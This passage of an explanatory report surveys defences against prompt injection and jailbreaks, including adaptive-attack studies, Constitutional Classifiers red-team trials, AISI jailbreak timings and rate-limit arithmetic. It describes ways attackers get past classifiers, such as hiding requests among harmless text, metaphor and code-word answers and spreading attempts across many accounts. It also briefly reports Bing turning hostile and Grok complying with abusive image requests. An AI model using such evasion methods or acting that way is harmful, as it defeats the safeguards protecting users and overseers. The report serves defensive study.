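The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar. Some protection carried over to the calendar, but almost none against the best attack program. Across both scenarios and all three programs, the attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable in general, and Shi and colleagues think this may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's better.

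In the calendar scenario, a written warning did more than retraining. With the Warning, the best attack program succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, while attacks on the retrained Gemini 2.5 without it succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adding the Warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. It isn't clear how much of the difference between 10.8% on the older model and 6.2% on the newer one was due to retraining. A developer in Google's position would still have had good reason to keep the Warning after releasing the retrained model.

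One advantage of retraining is that adversarial fine-tuning caused no noticeable loss of general ability, according to Shi and colleagues, whereas the Warning restricts what the assistant can do with private information.

### Attackers with ample resources

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked each defence with the automated method they thought most likely to beat it. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

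Prompt defences did very badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and sandwiching had held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, but adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. An optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks failed 96% to 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them.

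Sandwiching places its text in a similar position to the Warning, yet only 10.8% of attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded against the Warning. The two studies used different models, tasks and attack programs. The wording may also explain part of the gap, because sandwiching only restates the user's task, while the Warning forbids a specific harmful act.

Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The search program could see each filter's confidence score, so it could detect whether a change was helping even when the filter still blocked the text. Outsiders usually can't see these scores. The tests did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one limited part of a defence, because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

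Keeping a defence's design secret offered some protection. One defence runs the model a second time with a hidden task and checks for suspicious repetition. Attackers beat it 76% of the time when they knew nothing about how it worked, and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge.

Adaptive attacks also defeated three defences trained into models, succeeding 96% to 100% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against one of these defences. The developers had trained the models on attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues argue that such training rarely protects against new attacks. In image recognition, lasting improvements came only from generating new attacks against the model throughout its training.

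OpenAI has since applied that lesson on a large scale with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that trains alongside the models it attacks, so each adapts to the other. Wallace and colleagues used it to train GPT-5.6, which they describe as OpenAI's most robust model to date against prompt injection, though they consider the problem far from solved. The training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so a developer can't repeat it for every newly discovered jailbreak. Retraining on known attacks is quicker, but it may leave a model almost as vulnerable to the next variation as the old model with a filter.

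The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues tests whether an attacker with ample resources can break a defence. They say they did not try to measure how hard this is. By their standard, a defence fails even if breaking it takes a cluster of specialised processors 24 hours. A day's delay could be valuable for a stopgap, provided attackers can't simply copy the first successful attack.

### How many attempts a defence survives

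Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured more directly how long defenses hold up under repeated attack. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They hid three secrets in Gemini 2.5 Pro's system prompt, switched off the model's built-in safety filters, and let an automated attacker send 10 prompts per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacker revised its prompts based on the responses.

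| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening by text patterns and a language model | 39 | 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Marks around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Stated priority for the system prompt | 247 | 2,470 |
| Rules before and after the user's text | 277 | 2,770 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 | 5,000 |
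| Output filter | None in 500 | 5,000 |

The figures for individual defences seem to come from one run each, so their exact order is uncertain. But each defence leaked little or nothing for a long time and then leaked nearly everything in a single round. With rules on both sides of the user's text, the attacker had obtained only a fragment of the prompt after 25 rounds. A developer who tests a patch briefly, or sees no leaks in its first few days, could easily overestimate how long it will last.

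Deep and colleagues conclude that a model can't be relied on to protect itself, but their results for combined defences are better than this suggests. With every defence except the output filter in place, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. None of them revealed a secret, since the highest leak score was 0.10 and a single secret would have scored 0.30.

The output filter had a much easier task than a filter for dangerous content. It blocked any response that contained an exact piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could pass. Most jailbreaks are attempts to get information that can be worded in countless ways, so a developer couldn't list all the forbidden answers in advance.

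*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of existing defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The adaptive rate is nearly double the fixed one, but far below the 95% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against prompt defences with stronger attacks.

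### Different models and stronger attackers

The same instruction can work well on one model and fail on another. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), the attacks imitated the subject and style of the surrounding document. Spotlighting cut their success rate from 14.4% to 6.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but made little difference on a small Llama model (22.2% without it, 23.3% with it). Combining spotlighting with paraphrasing gave the lowest rates on all three models tested, between 3.3% and 10.0%. With only 90 attacks per condition, small differences could be due to chance.

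Detailed instructions seem to work better than general ones. *Just Ask* (2026) describes attempts to extract the system prompts of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Telling the models not to reveal the prompt made the extracted text only 6.0% less similar to the original, and on Claude it became slightly more similar. An instruction describing the known types of attack reduced similarity by 18.4%. A developer who has seen the attack should therefore describe it in the patch, although substantial information still leaked from every model.

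Some models also resist adaptive attacks much longer than others. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker bypassed the best single prompt defence on GPT-4.1 mini within 50 queries. A similar attacker failed against Claude Sonnet 5 after 900 queries. That attacker used GPT-4.1 mini to write its attacks, so the result is only weak evidence of how Claude would fare against a more capable opponent.

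To test the effect of attacker capability, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 cooperating AI agents try to make a model perform an action unrelated to its task (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, November 2026). They switched off Gemini's external defences, so the results measure only the protection trained into the models. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked, which makes the rates look worse than those in the earlier Gemini study. The actions were harmless in themselves, and a model might have resisted openly malicious ones more often.

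With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of 100 scenarios in which each model held out was:

| Model under attack | After 150 queries | After up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but more than doubling the number of queries raised the attackers' success rate from 13% to 34%. When weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Argon withstood 150 queries in 99% to 100% of scenarios. Against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which outsiders can run without a company's safeguards, it did so in about 97%. A defence can therefore become less effective as attackers gain access to better models, even if the model it protects doesn't change.

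Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small test with Google's external defences switched on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries, they broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An older public attack program succeeded in only 2. Without external defences, the same model failed in 99 of 100 scenarios, but that test used a stronger attacker, many more queries and different tasks, so the difference can't all be attributed to the external defences.

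## Red-team trials: how long classifiers hold against skilled people

The tests by Nasr and colleagues did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The main evidence on those filters comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system at its owner's invitation to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers can invent techniques that no test set contains. Their trials also show how many hours of skilled work it takes to get past the filters, which is important for a stopgap.

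### Rules, invented examples and two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories include school chemistry and the properties of household products, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block all chemistry.

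The team turns the rules into a filter in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. Software translates and rewords these texts and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and invents new attacks.
4. The team trains two classifiers on the results, along with a stock of ordinary harmless texts.

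The input classifier reads the user's whole request. It learns to block harmful requests, as well as attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the request.

The output classifier works while the main model is still writing, because chat users expect to see text as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training minimises this quantity:

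L = λ · L_text + Σ L_class(y, p_t), summed over every token t

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. L_class is large when the estimate is confident and wrong. L_text measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token. Including it helps keep training stable, and λ sets its weight. During training, the team gradually replaces p_t with the highest estimate so far, because in live use a single high score ends the answer.

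To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the two classifiers without changing the main model. Sharma and colleagues made such a change when they replaced rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with rules on chemical weapons alone. Anthropic later used the same method to narrow Fable 5's biology block.

The rules describe content, so the developer may not have to add a rule when a new jailbreak technique extracts content the rules already forbid. The developer can instead add the technique to the second step, and the software will apply it to thousands of existing examples. This is much like the proliferation step in rapid response.

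### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic recruited its red-teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

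Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To set a standard, the team had a model without safety training answer each question and listed the important details in its answers. An answer from Claude passed if it scored at least half as well against that list as the other model's answer. Participants knew how the defence was built, and for most of the trial they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

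None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues say they chose this goal because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers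 at every step of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

That calculation treats the steps as independent, which overstates the strength of the defence. A technique that gets one answer will probably help with the next, and an attacker who fails can try again.

A more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could offer such a product to the public. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and many more categories of allowed content, and tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks. The best-known figures from the paper therefore describe two different systems:

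| | Prototype | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Content blocked | Four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 people | Thousands of machine-generated prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computing | High | 23.7% |

The extra refusals amount to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The fall in attack success is less certain to last, because the test used fixed prompts that were not adapted to the new classifiers. It was still harder than most tests with fixed prompts, because some prompts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training and some were designed to get past classifiers.

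The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. With safety training alone, 14% obtained a harmful answer. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Without any safeguards, only 16% obtained a harmful answer, apparently because the participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers that the model often gave no useful answer.

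### A public demonstration

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, 339 people took part. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

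No participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, but had supplied parts of one answer and reworked the technique for some other questions. The other two got every answer without a technique general enough to count as universal. The four shared $55,000.

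The prizes may have affected the timing, since Anthropic announced them on the third day and the first complete success came three days later. Participants spent about 11 hours each on average, compared with about 26 in the earlier trial, so the breaks did not require unusually long effort from the group as a whole. Anthropic does not report how many hours each successful participant spent.

Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In real use, it could have watched for accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found, though a real attacker would also have more than a week.

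### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model answer in metaphors or code words. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not detect what the words stood for.

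These techniques make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score fell to 49% under one technique and 32.3% under another. The gap worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

The team replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the request as the model writes it. This made the output classifier unnecessary but raised the cost of screening by 50%. To reduce that cost, the team split screening into two stages. A small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which decided what to block. Since the first stage only refers cases onward, its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block anyone.

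In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already calculated. As the model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe gives each number a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

ψ_t stands for the activations at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. During training the team averages the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

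The probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a classifier are more independent than those of two classifiers, so text that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. A developer can add a probe without changing the model, but has to train a new one for the model's successor, because a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

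Red-teamers attacked all four designs with eight questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
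|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 techniques that beat the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average. With the exchange classifier in place, one technique got answers to all eight, after 100 hours. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design revealed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

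The reduction in cost is certain, but the evidence for better security comes from very few vulnerabilities. The oldest and newest designs had 14 between them, and if the two were equally strong, the newest would have at most one of those about 15% of the time by chance. The results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers used in sequence, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

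The refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, and some of those may have been real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the new system.

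### The AI Security Institute's timings

Anthropic itself organised all of the trials described above. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests systems from several companies, with their cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system, using a publicly known weakness. In the newer one, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new technique. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

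This roughly 40-fold increase comes from one attack on each of two unnamed systems, so it isn't a measured rate of progress. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and these produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The newer system's defences delayed the experts by most of a working day but didn't make the eventual answers much worse.

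The delay also applied only to a narrow subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Companies often build classifiers for a single subject, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. A developer who discovers a failure in another area may have no classifier there, so the 10-minute figure could better indicate how exposed users are.

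More capable models are not automatically better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment. That is encouraging for stopgaps, because a developer can invest in a classifier without waiting for the next model.

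### GPT-5.6 Sol and what followed

In 2026, AISI reported similar times for attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's models. It tested GPT-5.5 in the spring and developed a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but AISI could not verify the final configuration.

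For GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, the two organisations worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, such as finding security flaws and writing programs to exploit them. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the disguises that greatly reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy.

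AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that makes the final blocking decision, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An outside attacker would lack this access and would probably need longer, though how much longer is unknown.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, then ran the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as normal. It solved 10.0% with the original safeguards on and none after OpenAI strengthened them, though that last result applies only to this one jailbreak.

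OpenAI's safeguards are also weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On deliberately difficult test sets, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Part of the difference may be because defensive security work often looks like an attack.

The next step was to train the model itself to better resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Refusals rose much more on biology jailbreaks seeking the most severe kinds of help, from 10.3% to 98.2%. In the nearly eight weeks since GPT-5.6's launch, its users and the public had depended mainly on the layers outside the model to stop such requests.

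After retraining, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards and found no material loss of protection. Four private red teams found no new jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new techniques for getting help with writing exploits in its own searches. The company added protections against those too, and it keeps a team on call around the clock for further reports.

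### From a first break to a spreading one

A red-team trial measures how much effort a particular group of experts needs for a first break. The number of days this takes depends on how many people are trying. If 200 attackers each sent 100 queries a day to Anthropic's final design, they would find a high-risk vulnerability about every ten days at the trial's rate of one per 198,000 queries. With 2,000 attackers, they would find one about every day. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single vulnerability and attackers learn from their failures, so the chance of success per query isn't constant.

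Automation further weakens the link between the hours people need to break a classifier and the protection it provides. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool is limited less by working hours than by computing budget and the number of queries an account can send.

Trials also don't measure what happens after someone finds a working technique, which is when a real incident would begin to grow. A technique that took 30 hours to find may take minutes to copy. If its discoverer publishes it, many people can use it, but the developer can also see it. A discoverer who keeps it private reaches fewer targets but may keep using it for months. Red-teamers give their findings to the developer for a reward, so their trials cannot show whether publication or secrecy is more common.

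The rounds between AISI and OpenAI come closest to testing a stopgap that is repaired as attackers break it. If an attacker needed one day to find each new jailbreak and the developer needed three days to notice and block it, the attacker would have a working jailbreak three-quarters of the time. With the same three-day repair, Anthropic's forecast of one exposed day in every five to ten would hold only if each new jailbreak took between 12 and 27 days to find.

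## Counting attempts: what rate limits and account bans buy

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak by trial and error has to send every attempt through an account, and the developer controls the accounts. Limits on use reduce the number of attempts during the exposure window, or the number of people who can make them. The developer can tighten these limits without understanding the attack, so it can act in the first hours after the attack is discovered.

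### Kinds of limit

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. It slows an attacker's search for a working technique and, once the attacker has found one, limits how many forbidden answers the account can collect.

A turn limit caps the length of a conversation. It hinders attackers who persuade a model gradually and prevents failures that appear only in long chats, but it doesn't hinder attacks that fit into one message.

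An access restriction reserves a model or a feature for people who pay or prove who they are. Requiring payment details makes users easier to trace and extra accounts more expensive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a strict version of this. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

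A developer can suspend accounts whose requests repeatedly trigger the classifiers. This works only if the developer recognises failed attempts, and it most hinders attackers who fail often.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

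If p is 0.1%, then 100 attempts give the attacker a 9.5% chance, 1,000 give 63%, and 10,000 make success almost certain. A daily cap spreads those attempts over time, and extra accounts compress them again:

| Daily cap per account | Accounts | Average wait for a success | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 1 | 100 days | 26% |
| 10 requests | 10 | 10 days | 95% |
| 50 requests | 1 | 20 days | 78% |
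| 50 requests | 20 | 1 day | Almost certain |

Only the total number of attempts matters, so an attacker with ten accounts can cancel out a tenfold cut in the per-account cap. A cap of ten requests a day would also make most chat services nearly useless for regular users.

Limits combine well with filters. If a filter cuts each request's chance of success to 0.01%, an attacker with one account and ten requests a day has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 days, compared with 26% without the filter.

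### What repeated attempts achieve in tests

Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so the success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent several models random variations of each of 159 harmful requests until a variation worked or they reached the attempt limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unmodified, 41% within 100 variations, and 78% within 10,000. If every request were equally vulnerable, 41% after 100 attempts would imply over 99% after 1,000.

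The attack was cheap. A run of up to 100 variations on GPT-4o cost $9 and worked on half of the requests.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

ASR is the share of requests that yielded a harmful answer within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so limiting this attacker to 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000 would have cut the success rate only from 78% to about 62%.

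The explanation lies in the mixture of easy and hard requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own probability of success and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, this leads to:

ASR ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

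C is a constant, and α is small when many of the requests are very hard to unlock. Under this formula, cutting attempts tenfold multiplies the share of requests the attacker fails to unlock by 10^α. With α at 0.4, a value the team used in a simulation, that is a factor of 2.5. If an unrestricted attacker failed to unlock 10% of requests, one with a tenth of the attempts would fail to unlock 25%.

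Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and a small Llama model. After 1,000 attempts, the models had complied with between 72% and 100% of requests. For three combinations of attack and model, the researchers also measured how many attempts it took to reach 95%, and the number ranged from 223 to 484.

Small tests can badly mislead a developer setting a cap on attempts. If a request fails in all 100 test attempts, its estimated success rate p is 0, and the simple formula predicts that it will never succeed. Forecasts made this way for 1,000 attempts were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for the beta method. Attacks can also change rank as attempts increase, as on GPT-4.1 mini, where one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

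Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In experiments with up to 10,000 attempts on small open models, the exponent drifted upwards, so the share of requests for which every attempt had failed fell faster and faster. A developer who extends a fixed power law to very large numbers of attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests stay safe. Hughes and colleagues had seen hints of this, since their forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

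Repetition also magnifies errors in judging. In a test described in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but on 50% when a language model assessed the answers and about 42% in an informal manual review. By the same arithmetic, a judge that mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a success will wrongly mark 63% of requests as broken after 1,000 attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that attempts count only if they are genuinely different, so sending a prompt 1,000 times achieves no more than sending it once if the answer is always the same.

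Newer figures come mostly from prompt-injection tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for two older Claude models, and Anthropic published the GPT-5.6 Sol result in July 2026. The final column below applies the simple formula to the single-attempt success rate. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

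| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

A cap on attempts helps most when attempts are few and successes are rare, because halving the attempts then nearly halves the chance of a success. After 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, most of the scenarios that break easily have already been broken, so a cap at that level helps less.

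Fable 5.1's low rate comes from a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which an attack program had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, after training on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, that number would have been about 39. Anthropic's classifiers had redirected nearly all of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the result applies mostly to that model.

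### Suspension and linked accounts

A rate limit lets the attacker start again tomorrow, whereas a suspension ends the search on that account. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to suspension with probability d. The attacker continues until a success or a suspension, and the chance that success comes first is:

P = p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

With p at 0.1% and d at 1%, this is about 9%. The attacker can't raise it by being patient, but can by using more accounts. Ten accounts that the developer treats separately give the attacker a 61% chance. If the developer recognises that one person controls all the accounts and closes them together at the first detection, the chance goes back to 9%, however many accounts there were.

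AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the institute's automated search against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, many of them flagged, on accounts exempt from bans. With a limit of 50 requests a day per account, an attacker would need 440 accounts to send 660,000 queries in a month, even if the developer suspended none of them.

A classifier that screens one exchange at a time can't use this history. It treats each flagged request as an isolated failure, and it doesn't flag the attack that finally succeeds. The many near misses before that attack are much easier to detect if someone reviews them together. AISI therefore recommends monitoring batches of traffic for suspicious patterns in addition to screening individual exchanges.

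The simplest way to track an attacker's attempts is to count flags for each account, but this fails when the attacker spreads the attempts across many accounts. The developer then has to link the accounts through shared payment details, matching activity times or similar prompts.

Developers have faced opponents who can obtain accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of violating Anthropic's terms by training their own models on Claude's answers. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. The companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one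 replaced it.

Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but the pattern became clear when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. In one of the campaigns, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters exploited most.

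These companies wanted millions of answers, and few people looking for a jailbreak have comparable resources. But an attacker may be able to rent accounts from resellers instead of creating them. Linking accounts can also catch innocent people. A university class working on the same exercise would send similar prompts from many accounts at once, and tighter checks on educational accounts affect those students too.

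### Bing's turn limit

Microsoft set a turn limit on its Bing chatbot in February 2023, just over a week after launch, because the chatbot could become hostile or confused in long conversations. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist.

Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits* reports that on 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft said long sessions had confused the underlying model in a handful of cases.

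The session cap suited this failure because conversation length was part of the cause. Most limits only make a bad outcome less frequent, but this one kept conversations too short for the failure to develop. It worked without retraining the model or identifying which conversations were going wrong.

But the cap applied to everyone, and many testers asked for longer chats. Within five days, Microsoft had raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, and planned to raise the daily cap to 100, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) lists later limits of 15 turns per session and 150 per day, then 20 and 200 by 25 March, by which time the original session limit had quadrupled in five weeks. Raising the cap in steps let Microsoft see whether the old behaviour returned before allowing longer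 conversations.

### Grok's paywall

In January 2026, xAI tried restricting access to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. After an update in December, users had posted large numbers of nonconsensual sexualised images of real women and children on X. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found thousands of these images an hour.

Grok's image tools on X already had daily limits for free users, according to The Edge Singapore. Those limits did little because Grok usually complied. When p is close to 1, a cap of a few images a day still allows every user a few abusive ones, and X has a great many users.

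On 9 January, Grok began telling non-subscribers that image generation and editing were for paying users only. According to TechSpot, the presumed reasoning was that subscribers would be less likely to make anything illegal because X holds their names and card details. But the restriction did not make Grok any more likely to refuse requests for such images.

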